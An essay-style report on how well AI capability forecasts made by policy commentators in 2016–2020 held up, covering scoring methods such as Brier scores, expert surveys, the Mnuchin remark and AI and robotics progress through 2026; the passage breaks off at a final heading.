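# How well policy commentators' AI capability assumptions of 2016 to 2020 predicted later progress

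## The policy debate of 2016 to 2020 and the AI progress that followed

Between 2016 and 2020, artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of public policy. Governments published strategies, parliaments held inquiries, and think tanks, consultancies and newspaper columnists gave advice on jobs, road safety, weapons and schooling. Nearly all of this advice depended on assumptions about what AI systems could already do or would be able to do by a certain date. For example, a scheme to retrain lorry drivers makes sense only if driverless lorries are coming, and its right size depends on whether they arrive in five years or forty.

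A *capability claim* is a statement, or an unstated premise of a policy argument, about what AI systems can do or will be able to do by some time. A *policy commentator* is anyone who uses such claims to discuss policy, from a minister to a columnist. By December 2026 enough time has passed to compare many of the claims with events. The comparison matters because legislators wrote laws and treasuries set budgets based on these claims, and hardly anyone later checked which had come true. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, did invite such a check. Its preface expresses the hope that the report will be useful "for both its failures and successes" in predicting where AI would go.

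The comparison concerns what AI systems can do. Much of the period's writing was about whether the United States or China was ahead, and a commentator could be right about that and still be badly wrong about what the systems could do.

### What set off the debate

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer, as in older methods. To make a program that recognises cats, engineers feed it many thousands of labelled photographs, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Deep learning is machine learning with a neural network of many layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer below and passes the results up, so the early layers respond to edges and the later ones to ears and whiskers.

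Neural networks were decades old when they began to work very well. In 2012 a network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs from a thousand categories, with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. By 2015 the best networks had error rates below 5%, which was roughly the error rate of a trained person on the same pictures.

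In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, had built AlphaGo. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and some specialists had expected that computers would need another decade to beat the best players. The match drew a huge audience in East Asia, and ministers suddenly needed a position on AI.

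### Who took part

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the White House's National Science and Technology Council, noted that machines had overtaken people at some aspects of image recognition and judged human-level general intelligence very unlikely within 20 years. It then discussed rules for driverless cars and drones, the retraining of workers, and weapons. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study had reported a month earlier. Its expert panel, the best known of the period, had seventeen specialists, mostly in AI, who tried to picture a typical North American city in 2030.

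Parliaments also held inquiries. In Britain, a House of Lords select committee began taking evidence in the summer of 2017 and published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. That same month, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, asked whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by 2040, for instance by making it possible to track a country's retaliatory missiles. Consultancies wrote mostly about work. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated in January 2017 that already demonstrated technology could automate about half of paid work activities.

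Some of the most widely repeated claims were much shorter. Steven Mnuchin, then US Treasury secretary, told the news site Axios in March 2017 that AI taking over American jobs was 50 to 100 years away. Three months later, Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor and former head of Google China, argued in a *New York Times* op-ed that software would gradually replace bank tellers, telemarketers and even radiologists, and that governments should prepare to tax the winners.

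Some claims were made with much more care than others. The Stanford panel had most of a year to settle its wording. A minister can improvise a forecast on stage in a few seconds, and that forecast may still affect a budget more than the panel's.

### Narrow AI, general AI and the language model

Most of these writers distinguished between narrow and general AI. *Narrow AI* meant a system built for one kind of task, such as AlphaGo, which could only play Go. *General AI*, often called AGI for "artificial general intelligence", meant a system at least as able as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. All the AI that existed in 2016 was narrow. The panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence wrote that each application took years of focused research and had to be carefully built in its own way, which was a fair description of the field at the time.

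It also encouraged people to expect that AI would progress one application at a time, because every new ability would need its own research programme, and that an attentive official could anticipate each application.

The *large language model* doesn't fit well into either category, narrow or general. It is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text, chiefly by predicting what comes next, and that people can then use for many tasks without rebuilding it. One model can translate a letter, correct a program and explain a tax form, though nobody designed it for any of these tasks, so it is hard to call narrow. It may also fail at things that most adults find easy, so it isn't obviously general either. The older reports had no third category for such a system.

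A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions or tasks on which researchers compare AI systems; ImageNet is an example. Benchmarks let people quantify progress, although a high score does not mean that a system can do a job.

### From GPT-2 to the proofs of 2026

The AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in fluent English for a few paragraphs, though these usually contained some nonsense. GPT-3 followed in mid-2020, with 175 billion parameters and much the same design. People were surprised by how much the extra size improved the model. A user could describe a new task in a sentence, or supply two or three examples, and GPT-3 would often manage it with no further training. By then most of the period's policy reports were already in print, and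 their writers had formed their views of AI when its best-known successes were in image recognition and board games.

OpenAI introduced the technology to the general public on 30 November 2022, when it released ChatGPT, a free chat interface to a later model. By a widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million users about two months later.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely available *reasoning model*. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, and that its developers train by rewarding correct results. *Agents* came into common use over the next two years. These are models with added software that lets them browse the web, run programs and carry out tasks with many steps under little supervision. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four drivers of the improvement,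 all of which have kept working so far: initial training on text, training by reward, extra computing when the model answers, and better software around the agents.

When FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, appeared in late 2024, the best models solved under 2% of it. Todd puts the top score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. The evaluation group METR uses a measure closer to real work. It estimates the longest tasks, by the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. That figure reached three hours in April 2026. But AI assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks across the economy at the end of 2025, and as of October 2026 Todd saw no large effect on GDP or employment.

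The problems in FrontierMath already had known answers. In the autumn of 2026, AI began to settle famous problems that nobody had been able to solve. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

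On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University followed with a stronger Navier–Stokes solution. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that within hours of it, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the prime numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, but they do so irregularly, and Riemann discovered that the pattern is related to the behaviour of a single function, the zeta function. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that mathematicians had been trying and failing to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years.

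Alpöge did not write a conventional paper. He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their reasons are worth setting out, because nobody could read 17 million lines in a day:

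- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separate checking programs accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof of their own, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

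Who deserves the credit is a little less clear than the result. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) credited Claude, while Yates quotes Alpöge as saying "working with Claude".

### Robots in homes

Progress on household robots has been far slower. In 2016, the robots in people's homes were mainly vacuum cleaners, as the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence observed, and that is still broadly true. Driverless cars are further along, with Waymo's taxis carrying passengers in several American cities. But Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, judged in September that virtually all visible AI progress was in work that can be done inside a computer, and that robotics had no equivalent of ChatGPT for ordinary people to try. Newman also warns against trusting demonstration videos, since a video may show the only success in a hundred attempts.

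Trial results are better evidence. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure published tests of its humanoid robots in 30 homes that were not used in their training. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they succeeded in 56% of trials. A version that had not learned from Figure's dataset of human behaviour succeeded in 9%, so training on that data clearly helped. Still, few households would accept a robot that failed to finish the job in 44% of trials.

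Companies now offer a few home robots. Figure's rival 1X is taking orders for one called NEO at $20,000, with the first American deliveries due in 2026. Owners can book a remote human expert to supervise tasks too unfamiliar or complicated for the robot. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics is running a pilot, open to 1,000 households, that hires out a humanoid cleaner at $30 an hour. Each of its robots costs $50,000 to make. The experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, from August 2026, expected wider adoption to take years.

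Much of the difficulty comes from the setting. Frandino (2026) notes in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* that homes are cluttered and unpredictable, and that automation has struggled in them before. Factory managers, by contrast, can arrange a building around a machine. When BMW tried a Figure humanoid at its South Carolina plant in 2025, it added barriers and partitions, and the robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. About five million industrial robots were working worldwide that year, most of them nothing like a humanoid. Humanoid makers have shipped just over 38,000 machines so far in 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research count in 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), and the recent growth came mostly from parks, shops and other public places.

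*居家机器人，何时进家门？* (龚, 2026) reported in November from a technology fair in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Two wheeled robots made a bed together, one pausing whenever the other lost its grip on the quilt. A robot dog meant to find lost objects could not demonstrate this because of the crowd. Liu Shaoshan, who runs a robotics centre in Shenzhen, said that any single action was now the lesser problem, and that the hard part was to keep completing tasks safely and reliably in a home that keeps changing. The industry expected the first robots to reach ordinary homes in three to five years, to patrol the house, fetch things, put things away and give old people some non-medical help.

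## How to score a capability claim made in a policy text

The robot industry's forecast from Wuzhen was that the first robots would reach ordinary homes in three to five years, which means between late 2029 and late 2031. Whoever checks it will have to decide whether a few hundred trial households are enough, and whether a robot counts if a remote human sometimes has to help it. The claims of 2016 to 2020 raise a similar problem. Two people can agree about everything that happened after a claim was made and still disagree about whether it came true, so it helps to settle the scoring rules before looking at the outcome.

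### From a sentence to a verdict

The first step is to find the claim, which the text may state openly. The cover letter to the National Science and Technology Council's 2016 report makes two claims in one sentence. It says that machines are "very unlikely" to show broadly applicable intelligence at or above the human level in the next 20 years, and that they will match or beat people at "more and more tasks".

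But the claim is often an unstated premise, as in the scheme to retrain lorry drivers. One way to find such a premise is to ask what would have to be true about AI for the recommendation to make sense. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires American intelligence analysts to state an assumption explicitly when an argument depends on it. It also requires them to be clear about the likelihood, timing and nature of whatever they predict, partly so that someone can check the prediction later.

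Next, the grader describes the event that would make the claim true, in terms a stranger could check. "Broadly applicable intelligence" shows how hard this can be. In 2016 no system came close to it, so nobody needed a sharp definition. Ten years later, one grader might say language models obviously have it, while another might point to what they still get wrong. If the event is general AI as commentators used the term from 2016 to 2020, it has not happened yet.

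Capability (a system can do the task), deployment (a product that does it is on offer) and adoption (many people use it) need separate scores, because years can pass between them. Waymo already offers driverless taxis, but human drivers still make nearly all American car journeys. A 2016 article predicting that cars would drive themselves within ten years was right about capability, at least on some city streets, but wrong if it meant that driving would end as an occupation.

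The horizon is the time between a forecast and the date it refers to. The White House letter is dated 12 October 2016, so its 20-year horizon ends in October 2036. "More and more tasks" has no deadline, so even very slow progress would satisfy it.

The grader can then choose one of five verdicts:

- *Right*: events matched the claim within its horizon.
- *Too fast*: the outcome came later than the writer expected, or the deadline passed without it.
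- *Too slow*: the outcome came earlier than the writer expected.
- *Open*: the deadline has not passed, and events have not already settled the matter.
- *Not scorable*: the claim is too vague for any outcome to count against it.

The letter's claim about human-level intelligence is open, and its claim about more and more tasks is not scorable.

Open claims can be settled early in only one direction. The letter's forecast could prove too slow on any day before October 2036, but it cannot prove right until that month. A prediction of human-level AI by 2036 could prove right early, but it cannot prove wrong until the deadline passes. If a count made in December 2026 left out the open claims, it would include cautious long-range forecasts only when they were wrong and bold ones only when they were right, making bold forecasters look better than they are.

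Finally, the stated reason gets its own score. Suppose a columnist wrote in 2018 that lorry drivers would still have their jobs in 2025 because a computer could never learn to recognise a pedestrian. The columnist was right about the jobs, but for a badly wrong reason. Anyone deciding whether to trust that columnist again should care more about the reason, because the columnist will base other forecasts on it, and most of those will fail. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) similarly advises climate scientists to judge the certainty of each finding separately when one depends on another.

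### Putting a number on "very unlikely"

A verdict of right or wrong treats a writer who was 55% sure the same as one who was 99% sure. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes the difference into account:

Brier score = the mean of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

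Take "very unlikely" to mean 10%. If the event happens, the score is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. If it does not, the score is (0.1 − 0)², or 0.01. Other readings of the phrase give other scores:

| Reading of "very unlikely" | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The choice of reading matters a good deal when scoring a single claim, but much less when averaging over a batch. If a panel calls ten events very unlikely and one of them happens, its average score is about 0.093 if "very unlikely" is read as 5%, 0.09 if it is read as 10% and 0.10 if it is read as 20%. All three are good scores, and a comparison between two panels that depended on such small differences would not be very informative.

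The formula also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate or hedge. If the true probability of an event is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecast doesn't affect it. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the true probability.

Scorers can reasonably read "very unlikely" as 10%, though official scales differ. The phrase covers 0 to 10% on the scale that Mastrandrea and colleagues set out for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and 5 to 20% on the scale for American intelligence analysts. A Canadian intelligence unit printed "1/10" beside the phrase.

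Ordinary readers' interpretations of probability phrases vary far more than the scales do. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 volunteers sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what probability the writers meant. The best guesses for "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "very likely". The researchers suggest that people get less practice with unlikely events because they are more likely to notice things that happen than things that don't.

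When the official range appeared in brackets right after the phrase, the volunteers' own ranges overlapped with it by 66% on average, compared with 32% when they had no guidance. A table of definitions one click away barely helped, and fewer than half of the people who could open it did so. This suggests that a glossary at the back of a policy report may not fix the problem.

Experts also interpret probability words differently. In the early 1950s, American intelligence officers warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, according to the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay by the analyst Sherman Kent. Kent meant odds of about 65%. When he asked his colleagues on the board responsible for the text, they gave figures from 20% to 80%, as Collins recounts in *Words of estimative probability*.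 The attack never came, so the sentence scores 0.04 if read as 20% and 0.64 if read as 80%.

In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski used an online quiz to collect over 5,000 people's interpretations of probability phrases. They disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which British intelligence officially uses for a chance of 40 to 50%. A grader who converts such phrases into numbers should therefore show the result for several readings, and should not rank two commentators if their order depends on the reading.

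### A hard case: "50 or 100 more years"

On 24 March 2017, the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, told the journalist Mike Allen on stage that AI taking over American jobs was so far away that it was "not even on my radar screen". Allen asked how far, then interrupted the answer to suggest seven years. "I think it's 50 or 100 more years," Mnuchin said (GeekWire, 2017). Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017) reported that he was not at all worried about robots displacing people in the near future and was in fact optimistic.

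Read literally, Mnuchin's claim is that AI will not take over American jobs before March 2067, but he did not say how many jobs. If a modest number is enough, this happened within ten years, because every Waymo trip is a fare that a taxi driver might once have earned, and his date was four decades too late. If he meant most jobs, the claim is still open, since AI has had no large effect on employment so far.

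Mnuchin's remark that the subject was not on the radar screen helps to decide between the two readings. A Treasury secretary who expected AI to take a tenth of American jobs within his lifetime would hardly have said that, so he seems to have meant that AI would not displace workers on any scale worth his attention. On the literal reading, then, "too slow" is the fairer verdict for capability and deployment, while the verdict on large-scale adoption remains open. The claim can't be given a Brier score, because Mnuchin gave no probability and "I think" could mean almost any probability.

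Six days later, Murray (2017) defended Mnuchin in a *Fortune* column, *Give Mnuchin a Break*. After watching the video, Murray concluded that by "artificial intelligence" Mnuchin meant human-like, general intelligence, which many specialists also put 50 or more years away. On this reading, the predicted event is human-like AI taking American jobs, and the claim can't be scored until 2067 unless such a system arrives sooner.

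There is decent evidence for Murray's reading. Engadget's *Treasury secretary doesn't see AI as a threat to jobs* (2017), published on the day of the interview, reports that Mnuchin distinguished self-driving cars from R2-D2, the robot in *Star Wars*, "taking over your job". He therefore drew the distinction before the criticism began. He repeated it later that year to a House of Representatives committee, where, as Axios reported, he also said that robotics had arrived and that self-driving cars would be here "soon". AIER, an American economic research institute, pointed out that he had talked separately in the interview about automation replacing low-paid jobs.

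But Mnuchin also said that self-driving cars were not AI, because "that's computers and using real technology we have today". This was wrong, since the cars depend on machine learning to recognise what is around them. It could also make the forecast impossible to test. If a technology stops counting as AI as soon as it works, no working system can show that AI arrived in less than 50 years. A grader can score the charitable reading only by holding Mnuchin to "human-like" and keeping its meaning fixed as new systems appear.

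Even on Murray's reading, Mnuchin's reason is easier to defend than his conclusion. Human-like AI may be 50 years off, but that doesn't mean a Treasury secretary can ignore AI when thinking about jobs, because a driverless taxi can replace a driver without being anything like R2-D2. Mnuchin did call twice in the interview for investment in education and training, which would have been sensible however AI developed.

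His critics' claims should be scored the same way. Summers (2017), a former Treasury secretary, compared the remark to denying climate change and wrote that autonomous vehicles would affect millions of jobs within 15 years, "even on conservative projections". That deadline is March 2032, so the claim is still open. It may also be too easy to satisfy, because "affect" could mean anything from losing a job to using a new dashboard. It would be better for graders to choose a meaning now, before they know which one would favor Summers.

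### Traps for the grader

People remember Mnuchin's remark because it sounded foolish almost at once. A record of such remarks would mostly show which mistakes are memorable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same distortion in accounts of the 1950s. It argues that writers commonly exaggerate the hype in AI's early years because the hype came from a few prominent people, while others, such as the mathematician Claude Shannon, were much more cautious. Correct forecasts that something would *not* happen are especially easy to forget because no event reminds anyone of them.

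Once a grader knows what happened, a vague claim can seem to have predicted it, or to have predicted the opposite, depending on whether the grader likes the writer. It helps to divide the work between two people. The first copies out the claims and defines the event and deadline for each, without looking up what happened. The second then checks the outcomes. This is imperfect for claims from 2016 to 2020, because the first person will almost certainly know about ChatGPT, but it does stop people from adjusting a definition after checking the outcome.

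Some statements that look like forecasts are goals. When the British government said in 2017 that it wanted driverless cars on the roads by 2021, it was partly trying to attract the companies that might build them. The missed date doesn't prove that ministers expected to meet it. The grader should record such a statement as a goal, and score it as a forecast only if a policy depended on it coming true, as when a budget assumed it would.

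People may act on a warning and prevent what it describes, and the writer should not lose marks for that. If the warning is conditional, the grader first has to check whether the condition was met.

Even careful graders will disagree, so at least two people should score each claim separately and publish the cases where they differ. Those cases show which verdicts depend on judgement. A single grader may also be inconsistent. Kucharski showed each person in the quiz one pair of phrases twice, in a different order, and some changed their minds about which phrase meant the higher probability.

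### The 161 responses as a sample

None of these precautions helps if the grader picked the claims to make a point. It is better to start with a collection of texts that someone else compiled for another purpose, before anyone knew the outcomes.

A grader can take claims from a fixed list of policy texts, such as the public responses the White House collected in 2016. In June of that year, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2016) asked the public how the country should prepare for AI. It said that answers might be posted online unchanged and that "brevity is appreciated". Felten and Lyons (2016), two of the officials in charge, released all 161 responses on 6 September. The list has been closed since then, so readers can check whether a grader has left out sensible responses or added a silly one from elsewhere.

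The respondents had very different views. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, sent a submission and later described the exchange in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Castro and New (2016), in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, wrote for a think tank that wanted officials to ignore "alarmist narratives" about jobs and human extinction. Sampling only one of these camps would give a misleading picture of the debate.

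The responses to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) include jokes and duplicates. Respondent 10 wrote only to welcome "our new arificial overlords". Respondents 5, 6 and 7 are the same person, and 12 and 13 are the same text submitted twice. The first sixteen entries therefore come from only thirteen people, so a grader has to merge duplicates before counting anything.

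Those sixteen entries also show that much of the debate could not be scored. Several describe what AI will do, but none gives a date. Chris Nicholson of the software company Skymind wrote that driverless vehicles would affect 3.5 million American truckers and more than five million related jobs. Summers made a similar claim nine months later but added "within the next 15 years", so only his prediction can be judged too fast. A respondent who signed as "Concerned Truck Driver" warned that the job would disappear "if we research AI". That research went ahead, but the warning has no deadline either.

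To score the whole file, a grader would merge the duplicates, copy out every capability claim and give each one a verdict, including "not scorable". If that is too much work, the grader can score a random sample of entries. The share of unscorable claims is also worth publishing, because without it readers can't tell whether ten correct forecasts came from twelve claims or were the only ones among hundreds that anyone could check.

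The sample has weaknesses. People chose whether to respond, and many of them wanted something from the government. A one-line joke counts as much as a think tank's submission, although officials presumably paid more attention to the think tank. The sample also leaves out ministers and most newspaper columnists. The responses are therefore most useful for checking conclusions drawn from better-known texts. If famous reports mostly expected an ability to arrive later than it did, a grader can see whether less famous people writing at the same time made the same mistake.

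Later collections allow the same check for other years. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal research on computing, has published the responses to another request, made in autumn 2018. It also holds 10,068 responses to a 2025 request about the government's AI Action Plan, which will be a good sample for judging today's claims in the 2030s.

With 10,068 submissions to read, future graders will probably give much of the work to language models, which interpret probability words differently from people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven such expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but tended to give higher numbers for all of them except "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was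 for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. If a writer called an event possible and it never happened, the Brier score would be 0.26 with the models' number, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss, and 0.14 with the human one.

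## Claims that rested on expert surveys and panels

Few of the officials who wrote about AI could judge for themselves whether human-level AI was ten years away or a hundred, so they asked specialists. They then used the specialists' answers as premises, often leaving out most of the uncertainty.

### "At least decades"

In a White House report of October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council agreed with what it described as a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". But a footnote on the same page gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to "centuries from now", which is hard to reconcile with a consensus. Later in the report, the Council cited a survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which half the researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040.

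The year 2040 was 24 years away, which is barely consistent with "at least decades" and hard to reconcile with the cover letter, which called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. Someone who believed both the 2040 date and the cover letter would have to put the chance of human-level AI at perhaps 10% by 2036 and 50% by 2040, and nobody had a reason to think it was so likely to arrive in those four years.

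The Council did have grounds for discounting the survey, though it didn't mention them. Müller and Bostrom had collected its answers in 2012. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) point out in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that over 40% of the 170 responses came from groups devoted to artificial general intelligence, and that those groups gave the earliest dates. Müller and Bostrom also asked about an easier event than general AI, a machine that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person.

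The Council called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain", which was fair, but its own predictions were just as uncertain. One of its footnotes cites a large review which found that technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The forecast in the cover letter extended 20 years. The Council's main evidence for a late date was the field's history of optimism. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. That history is a good reason to distrust confident early dates, but it doesn't establish how unlikely an early date is.

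The Council concluded from this that worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that, whether or not the fears were justified, the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term, such as dealing with existing security and privacy risks and funding long-term research. This conclusion depended on the timeline more than the Council acknowledged, because a government that expected human-level AI in five years would surely want to do more than that.

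The 20-year forecast is still open. However, the Council also recorded three kinds of milestone that researchers thought might show general AI approaching:

- A system succeeds at broader, less structured tasks. The example was a robot as capable as a person at all routine housecleaning.
- One method replaces several separate ones.
- Training on one task carries over to others. The example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

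Language models now do what the translation example describes, and they have replaced many specialised methods for handling text. The housecleaning robot is still a long way off. The "very unlikely" judgement therefore looks weaker than it did in 2016, though it could still be right.

Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, objected within weeks. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) mocked the Council for noting that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He thought the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison. He reasoned that minds have a physical basis, so engineers will inevitably build machines that think as well as people and then better. He suspected the officials knew this and played it down to avoid alarming the public.

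That argument supports the view that human-level AI is possible, but it doesn't indicate when, and Hibbard gave no date, so his main claim can't be scored. He also expected AI to leave many people unemployed "in the near term", which looks too soon on any ordinary reading, since AI has still had no large effect on employment. He did better on language. Six years before ChatGPT appeared, he wrote that the richest technology companies were trying to make AI converse as well as people do, and that people would adopt talking machines as constant companions.

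### The Stanford panel

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its first report six weeks before the White House published its own. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes how the panel behind the Stanford report worked. Barbara Grosz chaired the committee that runs the study, and Peter Stone chaired the panel. The organisers had expected to prepare for several years, but they shortened the schedule because public interest in AI grew so quickly. The panel's seventeen members discussed topics online, drafted their sections in one day at a conference in February 2016, and agreed on the main messages in July. Grosz and Stone concede that the rush left the panel less diverse in geography and discipline than they had wanted.

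The panel also deliberately gave little weight to views it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic. This produced a sober report, as intended, but it is a risky way to forecast because a panel that sets aside extreme views at the start can't find out that one of them is right.

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence included the panel's best-known sentence on the long run in its overview, which said that no race of superhuman robots was on the horizon "or probably even possible". The claim about the horizon looks safe if it means 2030. The claim about what is possible has no deadline, and the overview gives no argument for it. The panel's extensive knowledge of AI in 2016 could not show what would be possible in 2100.

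According to Grosz and Stone, the report helped shape the White House's workshops and the documents that came out of them. The Council also cited it. Readers in 2016 who found the two reports reassuringly similar were therefore not seeing two independent opinions.

In December 2018, Grosz and Stone looked back on the report and stood by its outlook. They wrote that a "general purpose AI" capability, which someone could build into any device to make it more intelligent, "remains science fiction". This was true at the time, but OpenAI announced GPT-2 about two months later, and companies now add language models to many products, much as Grosz and Stone described.

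The second AI100 panel, which reported in 2021, was instructed to reflect on the first report (*Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, 2021). *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (Littman, Ajunwa and Berger, 2021) summarises the comparison. It mostly discusses social harms that were hypothetical in 2016 but no longer were by 2021, along with military and geopolitical questions that the first panel had left out. It does not score the first panel's expectations about AI capabilities. Elsewhere in the 2021 report, the panel reviewed an older list of challenges for AI and put mathematical discovery among those still open. Five years later, Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the maintainers of Lean certified as correct.

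The third report came out in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes its chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, as saying that since 2021 powerful general-purpose tools had gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality". The new panel was more modest about how long its report would stay current, and warned that it would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

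### The researchers' survey of 2016

A survey can show how far experts differ, which a panel's agreed wording hides. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey conducted in May and June 2016 of researchers with papers at the two leading machine learning conferences of 2015. The survey went to all 1,634 who could be contacted, and 352 replied. The respondents resembled a sample of the non-respondents in seniority, gender and country of origin, so there is no obvious sign that only enthusiasts answered.

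The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, the researchers put the chance at 10% within nine years and 50% within 45 years. That implies a chance of more than 10% by 2036, even though this event includes physical work and is harder to achieve than the Council's general AI. The White House was more confident than the field it relied on, although the results appeared too late for the Council to use.

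But the answers depended heavily on the wording. The survey team instead asked some respondents when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, and their 50% date was 122 years away. This makes little sense, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. When the team asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, the median answer was 40. When they asked for the chance in 40 years, the median answer was only 30%.

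Answers also differed greatly by where respondents had studied. Researchers who had taken their first degrees in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. A policy writer could have quoted 2046, 2061, 2090 or 2138 from the same survey and honestly called it the view of AI experts. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion. They worked on things like computer vision or robot arms and may never have considered the question in those terms.

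### Scoring the 32 tasks

The survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. For each task, some respondents estimated the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

Levermore (2023) checked these forecasts in February 2023 and judged that AI had done ten of the tasks. The experts' probabilities implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, and Levermore tested whether a different view of the overall pace would have done better:

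| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 |
| Every task takes 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every task takes 1.5 times less | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

The experts evidently had the overall pace about right, but it is less clear that they knew which tasks would come first. Someone who had said 28% for each of the 32 tasks, which also implies a total of nine, would have scored about 0.22. Levermore's method scores the experts a little too harshly because it rounds most of their probabilities down. Even so, most of their success seems to have come from getting the total about right.

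For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median date for a 50% chance of success was exactly ten years away. Alexander thinks the researchers were describing how hard each task felt, giving about three years for an easy one, five to ten for a medium one and fifty for a hard one. That method works well if the medium tasks happen to take five to ten years. In 2022 a new group of researchers gave similar answers to the same questions, and expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although it had reached that level in 2019.

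The result also depends on the date of the check. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) also scored the 2016 survey, counting only public achievements up to the start of 2022. The forecasts implied about four by then, and there had been two. That gap could be due to chance, but a reader would naturally have concluded that the experts expected progress slightly too soon. By Alexander's dating, AI managed six more of the tasks during 2022.

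### The count in December 2026

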